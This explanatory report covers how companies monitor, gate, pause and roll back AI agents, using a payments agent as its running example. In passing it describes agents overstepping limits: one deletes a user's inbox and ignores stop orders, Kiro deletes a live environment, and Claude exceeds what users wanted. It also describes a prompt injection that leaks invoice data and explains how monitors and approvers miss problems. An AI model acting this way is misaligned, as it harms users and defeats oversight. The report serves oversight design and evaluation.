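Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the bad payments and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Of the day's 1,000 payments, 10 are bad, so the monitor flags 9 bad payments and about 50 of the 990 good ones. The clerk receives about 59 flags, and more than five in six are false because good payments outnumber bad ones 99 to 1.

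| Monitor and error rate | Bad payments flagged | Good payments flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bad payments; catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9 of 10 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1 bad payment; same monitor | 0.9 of 1 | 50 | 2% |
| 10 bad payments; catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.5% | 6 of 10 | 5 | 55% |
| 10 bad payments; catches 21%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.1 of 10 | 1 | 68% |

As the agent improves, the flags get less informative. With one bad payment a day, the clerk still gets about 51 flags, and on average only one in 56 is real. A stricter threshold makes each flag more likely to be real but lets more bad payments through.

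The rates in the last row come from *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), which tests a monitor that checks inside a model for signs that an agent is about to leak data. At its strict setting, the monitor caught 21% of the leaking tool calls and flagged 0.1% of calls in runs where the agent refused to leak anything. Payments are a different problem, so the row only illustrates how steep the trade-off can be.

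Flags can be worth checking even when few of them are real. If each bad payment costs $4,200 and the clerk recognises all nine real flags, the 59 flags save $37,800, or roughly $640 each, which is far more than a few minutes of checking costs. If the errors were $20 overpayments, each flag would save about $3, and the company would do better to let some errors go. Both calculations assume that the clerk checks the fiftieth flag as carefully as the first, and that the company couldn't have recovered the money anyway.

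*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) gives a simple procedure for this choice. The company sets a limit, α, on the share of good actions it will tolerate flagging. It then picks the threshold *t* that maximises *R*₁(*t*), the share of bad actions flagged, while keeping *R*₀(*t*), the share of good actions flagged, at or below α. With α at 1%, the payments clerk would see at most about ten false flags a day. A vendor's overall accuracy score isn't enough to choose the threshold, because it averages over many thresholds that the company would never use.

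The company also needs to know whether a false-alarm rate is per step or per run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the chance that a safe sequence sets off the alarm at any point, which can be far higher than the rate per step. If each step of a 20-step run has an independent 5% chance of a false flag, 64% of safe runs will contain at least one. This may be tolerable when someone only has to glance at each flag, but not when each one stops the agent, which is why *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* recommends the stricter threshold for halting.

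Another way to reduce the burden is to sort the flags. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms for human review and leaves the original alarms in force, so a mistake in the ranking delays a real alarm but does not delete it.

### Matching detection to stakes and reversibility

In September 2025, the non-profit Partnership on AI published a proposal for deciding where flags are worthwhile. Its 13 authors, who came from universities, civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft, argue that the need for real-time detection depends on how serious a failure would be, how easily someone could undo it, and what the agent's design allows it to do.

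Stakes are high when an agent handles sensitive data, can create legal liability or affects someone's health, and low for scheduling and summarising. Financial transactions, deleted records and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. An agent that picks its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow, because its failures can be harder to see and can spread from step to step.

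The proposal calls for detection before an action, during it and across several steps. For the payments agent, a program could compare each invoice with earlier ones before payment, check the bank's reply during payment, and review each supplier's total at the end of the day. Reading an invoice needs none of these checks, so the company should rate individual actions as well as the agent as a whole.

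The proposal doesn't specify how sensitive the detection should be, but its factors are consistent with the arithmetic above. A serious, irreversible mistake justifies a threshold that produces many false flags. If someone can easily correct a mistake the next morning, a daily report may be enough.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026), the proposal's lead author and a colleague complain that companies now choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets rather than risk. They want companies to log less routine detail and concentrate on high-stakes uses. They also recommend running a check that needs little computing power on everything, and a more demanding check only on what the first one flags. Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of one of its safety filters from 23% to about 1%.

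Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restricting what agents can do, which some people prefer to monitoring them, only helps with failures that someone predicted. I think this is right for the duplicate invoice, since the agent has to be able to pay suppliers and $4,200 is a normal amount. But flags based on fixed rules have the same limitation.

### When software acts on a flag

A flag can go to a program that corrects the agent, with no person involved. This is faster, but a false alarm may ruin work that was going well. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small model that predicted when an agent was about to fail. The model scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. With these interventions, one agent's success rate on a set of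 factual questions fell by about 26 percentage points.

Whether intervention helps depends on three quantities: the share of tasks that would fail without it (*p*), the share of those failures that it rescues (*r*), and the share of otherwise successful tasks that it breaks (*d*). Intervention helps only if *p* × *r* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*. In a trial on simulated household tasks, an agent failed 89% of the time, *r* was 12% and *d* was 56%. The formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 points, because there were so few successes to break. In the full test, the best setting gained 2.8 points.

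By contrast, only 1% of the payments agent's payments go wrong. If the software cancelled every payment the monitor flagged, it would prevent 9 bad payments and cancel about 50 good ones. Sending the flags to a clerk does much less harm, because the clerk can release the good payments.

Automatic correction seems to have helped in the case of Wink, which runs alongside programming agents at Meta. A second model regularly reads the agent's trace and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool failures. When it finds one of these problems, it adds advice to the agent's conversation. For example, it advises an agent that keeps rereading an unchanged file to use the copy it already has.

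Nanda and colleagues tested Wink on live work. Wink only detected misbehaviour in 711 runs, and also corrected it in another 759. The detector found misbehaviour in 18.61% of its checks without correction and 15.14% with it, a relative fall of about 19%. But these figures come from Wink's own detector, so they don't establish that the finished code was better. The significance test also treated every check as independent, though each run contained about five checks, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

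A separate 15-day trial used some measures that didn't depend on the detector. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. These are small gains, and fewer interventions could also mean that engineers missed more. Engineers can't see Wink's advice, so when they review the code they can't tell if the agent needed correcting six times. The company should at least log those corrections.

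### Replaying a run to test an intervention

A run that succeeds after a supervisor steps in might have succeeded anyway. To check, Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, replay the run with and without the intervention. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. The simulation can return to the exact state before any action.

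The supervisors in this experiment were five AI models. Each reviewed 87 recorded runs, 62 failed and 25 successful, without being told which were which. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor was shown the run so far and could let the action proceed or replace it with another. It could replace only one action per run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from the original action. Canale and Soulis measured the effect of the intervention as the difference in success rates, and subtracted five points for each interruption.

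| AI supervisor | Net score over all 87 runs | Effect on failing runs, before the interruption charge | Interventions on 25 good runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 |

All five supervisors helped, and their false alarms did almost no damage, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. This is a much better result than Vasudev and colleagues got. One likely reason is that these supervisors proposed a specific action, while the earlier software only undid a step or warned of failure.

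The supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, yet raised the success rate on those runs by only 31 to 46 points. Evidently they found it easier to notice a problem than to fix it with one action. GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, at 45.2 points, when it saw the whole failed run and knew it had failed. Working live, it tended to intervene early and have the agent read another document or order, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterward. A company shouldn't choose a live supervisor by how well it explains past failures.

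The scores probably overstate how well these models would do in ordinary use. Canale and Soulis chose failures that the agents made repeatedly, and 71% of the runs were heading for failure, compared with 1% of the payments. Even the lowest false-alarm rate, one in 25 good runs, would produce about 40 false flags among 990 good payments. Two-thirds of the failing runs came from a single agent, and all of them took place in one simulation. The gap between the top two supervisors is too small to be meaningful. The experiment is also weak evidence about human supervisors, who would have to read up to 38 checkpoints in a run and might lose concentration well before the end.

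### When no single step deserves a flag

Some failures build up gradually. An agent might read a confidential file, write a summary and email it to someone outside the company. Each action can be part of a normal task, but together they leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori call this "safety drift" and tried to predict it by tracking the most sensitive data an agent had seen, the most powerful tool it had used and whether its actions could be undone. They used earlier runs to estimate how likely an agent in each state was to commit a violation within a given number of steps.

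On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of violations and wrongly flagged 11.8% of safe runs. It gave an average of 3.7 steps' warning. An AI judge that looked at one step at a time caught 52.6% of violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of safe runs. Showing the judge the last three actions raised detection to 57.9% but also raised false alarms to 47.1%.

This result is weaker evidence for tracking the whole sequence than it looks, because the monitor may mostly have learned which tasks were risky. The paper reports violations in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of 157 technical runs. Flagging all the runs in the first two groups and no technical runs would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs. The violation labels are also doubtful, because they came largely from the same rules as the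 monitor's risk levels, and those rules couldn't detect whether an email still contained private data.

A more general method is to keep a running total of small deviations. Dubey uses a version called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Suppose the payments agent may accept invoices up to 2% above the agreed price, and one supplier starts charging 1.5% extra every time, which never breaks the rule. The monitor adds each invoice's excess to a total and subtracts an allowance of 0.5 points for ordinary variation. Each overcharge then adds one point, so a threshold of ten produces a flag on the tenth invoice. Correct invoices lower the total, but it never falls below zero, so even a long run of them can't offset later overcharges.

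*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) describes a case of this in which a computer agent had to turn the volume up to maximum. The agent finished the task at step 4 but kept taking actions that looked like reasonable attempts to confirm the result. No single action was odd enough to trigger the alarm, but the deviations added up, and the monitor raised it at step 6. This is a single selected example, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

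A running total works only if each step looks at least slightly unusual, so it can miss a change of goal when every step follows naturally from the one before. Dubey found that every monitor that measured how surprising each step was missed slow changes of goal, even though abrupt changes were fairly easy to catch. Comparing the agent's current work with the user's original request may help, but the one measure of this general kind that Dubey tried detected slow drift only weakly.

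Drift can also happen across many runs. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons change. A monitor that only counts approvals would miss the change. The paper proposes tracking the agent's written reasoning for large, lasting shifts, but acknowledges that this text is only a proxy for how the agent reaches its decisions. Such a shift is a good reason to review a sample of cases, but not to stop the agent.

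A flag for drift has to show the sequence that caused it. A clerk who sees only the supplier's tenth invoice, which is 1.5% over the agreed price and within the rules, is likely to dismiss the flag. The clerk needs to see all ten invoices and know that the company has already paid nine.

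## Validators who approve actions before they take effect

A flag helps only if someone acts on it in time, whereas an approval gate makes the agent wait for an answer. The validator has complete control over the payments agent in principle, but actual control depends on which actions are sent for approval and how carefully anyone reads them.

### How an approval gate works

An approval gate first has to intercept the action in the software that carries out the agent's tool calls. A written instruction to the agent is a poor substitute. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

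The software also has to decide which actions need approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud division, recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring one approver for low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS advises using fixed rules to sort the actions, because a language model that reads the same documents as the agent could be misled by the same hidden instructions and rate a dangerous action as harmless.

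The gate then shows the request to the validator. AWS warns that review becomes a formality if the screen shows only the proposed action. It should also show the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the possible consequences, with the most important facts first. For the second $4,200 payment, those facts are the earlier payment and the purchase order listed on both invoices.

Most gates let the validator approve or reject an action. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some people who tried Magentic-UI also wanted to suggest an alternative. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, a clerk who rejects the duplicate payment wants the agent to leave that invoice alone rather than try again through another bank account.

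If nobody answers, the request times out. AWS recommends passing it to a second reviewer or a manager, and normally blocking the action if they don't respond either. Silence should count as refusal when a wrong action would do more harm than a delay. A late payment may lead to a fee and an apology, but the company may never recover money it paid by mistake. Silence can count as approval when the action is protective. If the agent asks to put a suspicious payment on hold and nobody answers, the hold should go ahead, because someone can release the money later.

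The software must execute exactly the action that the validator approved. Suppose the clerk approves a payment of $4,200 to a supplier's usual account, the bank rejects the account number, and the agent finds a newer one in the supplier's file. The agent needs a new approval to pay that account, even though the supplier and the amount are the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the gate take the tool, file and recipient from its own records instead of the agent's description, and repeat the check if any of them changes after the review.

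Matching the text of a command isn't always enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Approval should therefore cover only the version of the script that the validator could inspect.

Finally, the gate keeps a record, for which AWS lists the reviewer's identity, the action, the decision, the times of the request and the answer, and whether the request went to anyone else. The times are useful because an approval two seconds after a complicated request suggests that nobody read it.

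### Standing permissions

Repeated approval requests are tedious, so many products let users approve a kind of action once and skip later requests. Users then approve later actions before knowing their details. AWS accepts this for routine operations if the permission names a specific command or resource and someone can revoke it. It advises against "wildcard" permissions, which remove human review from every future action of a given type.

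For example, a rule that approves any payment under $5,000 to an existing supplier could shorten the clerk's queue considerably, but the clerk would never see either $4,200 payment.

Many users approve broad sets of actions in advance. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let the agent run some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python that can run almost anything. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that "always allow" choices reduce user fatigue but silently widen the range of actions the system permits.

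Having people write their own rules in advance may not help either. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. One group approved or denied every action. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private data. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions, and the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points fewer.

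The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that came back to them, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Perhaps writing rules made them feel already protected, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Some of the approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison somewhat. Still, companies shouldn't assume that writing rules will make later approvals more careful.

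### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of scrutiny that comes from answering many approval requests. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. This bias can affect a validator on the very first request. For example, a validator might believe the agent's note that it found no duplicate payments, even though the earlier payment is on the same screen. Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue, but a validator who trusts the agent too much also needs an easy way to check its claims.

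Correcting an AI's mistakes should be easy because people tend to avoid extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took more effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Anthropic tested approvals by hiring 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

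Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer at work. But if only about one in six caught the command when it appeared early in a session, fatigue can't fully explain why testers missed it.

Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more freely.

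People who reviewed code carefully weren't much more careful than others about approving actions. Of those who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code later can't replace checking actions before they run, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

### What a high approval rate means

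Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published earlier in 2026, reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August the company's figure was 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe commands.

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well a validator is checking. If 10 of the day's 1,000 payments are bad, a perfect validator would have an approval rate of 99%, only one point below that of a validator who never looked. A validator with a 97% approval rate would be rejecting at least 20 good payments, even though a rate that high might suggest carelessness.

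In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Skimming a request to read a harmless file is a reasonable way to save time for checking a deletion. However, 20.6% approved requests by default and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which suggests some real carelessness.

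Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger, because a user can reject a safe plan to get a different design. Anthropic's planted command is better evidence of carelessness than either rate, because users should have rejected it.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic responded by removing most of the prompts. In auto mode, Claude can read files and edit those inside the project folder without a check, since users can review the edits through version control. A second AI model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, checks most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services. It blocks anything doubtful in a quick first pass, then rechecks the blocked actions in a slower second pass.

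If the classifier still blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude has to ask the user. If there is no user, the software ends the run.

The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. That 17% is only about nine misses, so the true rate could be quite different.

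In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89%), including 800 that human testers approved. The testers rejected only six that auto mode would have allowed. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans.

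This comparison is limited because Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the test, and the testers had little at stake. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the 52 real cases included actions that looked like helpful problem-solving. Anthropic conceded in an earlier account that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems. But few users seem to review every action carefully, so auto mode is probably an improvement for most of them.

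### What the validator sees

Some bad actions look harmless in isolation. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a validator who sees only the request can't tell that it breaks the user's instruction.

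Hossain and colleagues tested four displays with 80 volunteers, 20 per display. Each volunteer made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
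| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The last display also showed how those facts were connected, for example by stating that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. This may have helped further, but the estimated reduction compared with the log was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display. Half the requests in this experiment were bad, which probably kept people alert. They might do worse with payments, where only one in 100 is bad.

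Three Magentic-UI studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published in February 2026, with 12 people in each, show that a better display may improve accuracy only a little. The second study compared summaries of finished tasks. People judged 57% of answers correctly with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 63% with a short text linked to evidence, and 77% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They also took longest with the list, about 525 seconds per task compared with 390 for each of the other designs. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

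The final design, which linked each item on the list to the evidence, raised accuracy only slightly, from 72.9% with the ordinary log to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The average time to spot a wrong answer fell from 271 seconds to 230, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance. Among those who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

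The green tick marks in the new design may have contributed to this false confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log listed it as complete, even if the log was wrong. Users could mistake the tick for independent confirmation when it only repeated the agent's claim.

People in the last two studies judged finished work, took several minutes over each answer, and in the final study could search the web freely. A validator has to judge an action before it happens, usually in less time. The studies are therefore useful for deciding what to show validators, but not for predicting how many bad payments a clerk would stop.

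### Reviewing 59 payments or all 1,000

The monitor in the payments example flags 9 of the day's 10 bad payments and about 50 good ones. Suppose the gate holds only these, and the clerk rejects 70% of the bad ones among them. On average, the clerk stops 6.3 of the 10 bad payments, approves 2.7, and never sees the remaining one.

If the clerk reviewed all 1,000 payments with equal care, the gate would stop seven errors. That is less than one extra error a day for 17 times as many decisions, and equal care is unlikely. Reviewing everything stops more errors only if the clerk still catches over 63% of them. The success rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%. If the clerk's rate fell by the same proportion, from 70% to about 21%, the gate would stop only two of the ten errors. A coding test can't give a reliable figure for invoices, but reviewing everything could easily be worse than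 reviewing only the flagged payments.

Validators can also delay good payments by rejecting them. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people using the best display refused about 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the clerk would hold up about 7 good payments when reviewing only flagged payments and about 140 when reviewing every payment.

Even 59 requests may be too many, since Anthropic's testers did worst after 50. The company could use software to block payments that are certainly duplicates and send the clerk only those that need judgement. Hossain and colleagues similarly suggest that software handle the clear cases and people receive those where evidence is missing.

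### What makes a validator independent

A validator adds little if all the evidence comes from the agent. If the clerk sees only a note that says "no duplicates found", the approval just repeats the agent's check by invoice number. The clerk needs to see the purchase orders or the bank's records directly. Anthropic applies the same principle to auto mode by hiding Claude's explanations from the classifier, so that Claude can't talk it into approving something. The classifier also can't see tool results, and it became worse at recognising overreach when Anthropic showed it both. It is still an Anthropic model, though, and may share some of Claude's blind spots.

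Validators can miss an agent's mistake if they rely on the same information as the agent. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, after outages on its shopping website, Amazon attributed one incident to an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon then required more reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Those reviews can catch such a mistake only if the senior engineers know that the wiki is wrong.

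Incentives also matter, although there is less evidence for this. A developer who approves an agent's commands usually wants the task finished. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". A validator from another team has less reason to hurry, but may refuse too many actions if the delays affect someone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability. This suggests that incentives affect a validator's decisions, but doesn't show by how much.

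The validator must also be able to block an action, not just object to it. If the agent can send the same payment through another tool, or a manager overrules every rejection, the approval step only delays the payment. A company can test this by having the clerk reject a dummy payment and checking whether it goes out anyway.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services went down after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, and the outage lasted 13 hours.

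According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. AWS normally requires a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it. Gizmodo adds that two people usually have to approve the changes Kiro proposes, but that the engineer in this case had broader permissions.

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. It attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. Amazon also says Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

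Both accounts agree that the permissions were too broad. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, distinguishes between an agent's "nominal autonomy" and its "effective autonomy". Nominal autonomy is what the agent's official workflow permits, while effective autonomy includes everything it could reach with its tools and credentials if a control failed. Kiro's changes officially needed two people's approval, but with the engineer's credentials it could make them without a second person.

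Amazon is probably right that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, which is a reason to put the gate on the live system instead of relying on the agent's settings. When Kiro asks its user for authorisation, that one person's approval can't replace a two-person sign-off. A gate on the live system would require the second approval whether a person or an agent requested the change. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

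### Green's case against relying on human review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues more broadly against this kind of safeguard. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the job the policies give them. He argued that human oversight then does harm by creating a false sense of security and making flawed algorithms easier to adopt. For example, a finance director who would otherwise reject an agent that makes ten wrong payments a day might accept it if told that a person approves every payment.

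Green wrote about government algorithms, but the evidence from AI agents strongly supports his first point. Anthropic's testers caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 planted commands that auto mode would have allowed. A company that added such reviewers as a second line of defence would gain very little protection.

How well human review works depends heavily on its design, so poor results from badly designed approval gates don't prove that every gate will fail. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, better information cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. A reviewer who sees 59 selected payments, with the earlier invoices beside them, has a much easier job than one who faces 1,000 requests with no context.

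This reply justifies only review that someone has tested. Green similarly proposed that agencies show evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. A company could gather such evidence about its payments clerk by planting a few duplicates in the queue each week, with no real money behind them, and counting how many the clerk rejects.

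## Pausing, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

A validator who rejects a payment stops it before the money leaves the company. An observer who notices a problem in a running agent has a harder job, because the agent may have finished some actions and be partway through others. The observer has to halt the right part of the work, and somebody then has to repair what the agent has already done.

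### Six ways to intervene

Supervisors can stop an agent, pause it, redirect it, or restore the systems it has changed. AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework for governing agents, describes a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing the agent's tool calls, moves on to cutting it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch.

| Intervention | What happens | In the payments example | What it leaves unsolved |
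|---|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent keeps working, but software limits how often it can make tool calls | One payment every five minutes instead of every 28.8 seconds | Wrong payments still go out, only more slowly |
| Pause | The agent halts and the software keeps its state | No new payments until the clerk has compared the two invoices | Payments already sent |
| Redirect | The agent continues under new instructions | The agent skips this supplier and moves on to the next | The agent may misread or ignore the instruction |
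| Isolate | The agent keeps running but loses access to some systems | The agent can read invoices but can't reach the bank | Payments already sent, and any route to the bank that nobody closed |
| Stop | The run ends, and resuming means starting again | The agent makes no more payments today | Payments already sent, and half-finished work |
| Rollback | Someone restores the affected systems to an earlier state | The accounts department restores this morning's ledger | Effects outside those systems, such as money in a supplier's account |

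Throttling gives people time to find out whether anything is wrong. If the payments agent were limited to one payment every five minutes, it would make a wrong one about every eight hours instead of every 48 minutes, but most suppliers would get their money late.

Redirecting works well when the agent has misunderstood the task but is otherwise behaving normally. It is a poor choice when the agent has already ignored an instruction, because redirecting relies on the agent following another one.

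### The cost of pressing stop

A stop button gives little protection if people are reluctant to press it. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that because an emergency stop can cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, people tend to let the process run on or find unofficial workarounds. Herrmann proposes a third option, an intervention that changes the system's behaviour for a limited time and ends without a restart.

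One example is a truck's brake assistant, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. When a car joins the motorway close in front of the truck, the assistant may brake when the driver doesn't want it to. Some drivers therefore switch it off and occasionally forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a preset time, after which it comes back on and signals that it has done so.

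This example supports automatic resumption better than it supports the claim about reluctance, since these drivers do use the off switch. Herrmann argues from theory and examples, and offers no experiment comparing the two kinds of button. Simple arithmetic still supports the argument. Suppose that stopping the payments agent costs $1,000 in staff time and late fees, while holding one payment for a few minutes costs $10. Acting on one of the flags in the earlier example saves roughly $640 on average. A clerk who can hold one payment should therefore act on every flag, but a clerk who can only stop the whole agent would be right to ignore a single flag, even though about one in seven is real.

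The preset timer is harder to apply to the payments agent. A merging car soon moves away, and with it the reason for suspending the brake assistant, but a fault in how an agent checks for duplicates will still be there when the timer runs out. A pause on the payments agent should therefore last until somebody lifts it. Because the agent normally makes about 125 payments an hour, a forgotten pause would delay many of them, so the software should pass the decision to a second person if the first doesn't respond.

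Herrmann also distinguishes an intervention, which is temporary, from a reconfiguration, which permanently changes how the system works. For example, if one person turns a knob on an office coffee machine to get a stronger cup, the next person should still get the usual strength. But if almost everybody turns the knob, someone should change the default setting. By the same reasoning, a company should record every pause and the reason for it. If the clerk keeps pausing the agent because one supplier bills for each order in two equal parts, the company needs a new rule for that supplier.

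### What a sound pause involves

Suppose the clerk notices the second $4,200 payment at 10:40 and presses pause. The software first has to block new tool calls. It should do this at the point where it carries out the model's requests, because the model may be halfway through writing another one. The model can finish writing that request, but the software won't carry it out.

Next, the software has to deal with calls the agent made before the pause. It can cancel any that are still waiting in its own queue. If a call has finished, the software records the result. A call that has gone to the bank but received no reply is harder to handle, because the bank may have accepted the payment, rejected it or never received it. If the software cut the connection, the company would lose the reply without necessarily preventing the payment. The software should instead mark the outcome as unknown and check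 with the bank.

In this example, the bank has accepted the second $4,200 payment and will release the money at 11:00. Pausing or stopping the agent won't prevent this, because the bank already has its instruction. The clerk has 20 minutes to cancel the payment separately with the bank. A screen that shows only "agent stopped" could easily lead the clerk to believe the money is safe.

The software also has to save the agent's state, including the goal, the plan, the trace, the status of every call, and any approvals people have given or refused. It should save the agent's restrictions word for word, because a summary of a long run may leave them out. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned about this problem in long-running tasks and says organisations may need to repeat critical instructions.

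Other work may depend on the paused payment. One program may be about to email the supplier that the money is on its way, and a second agent may be preparing the day's cash forecast. Both should wait, or at least treat the payment as undecided. Otherwise, the company may cancel the payment and still tell the supplier to expect it.

The software then notifies the people who have to act. The clerk who pressed pause knows why, but the treasurer and the purchasing manager may only see that payments have stopped. They need to know which work is on hold, what the agent has already sent, who will decide and by when.

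Before a paused agent resumes, someone has to check whether its saved information is still true. During an hour's pause, a colleague may have paid an urgent invoice by hand, a supplier may have withdrawn a bill, some approvals may have expired, or the account may no longer hold enough money. The agent's saved state doesn't include these changes, so the software should read the current records before the agent acts.

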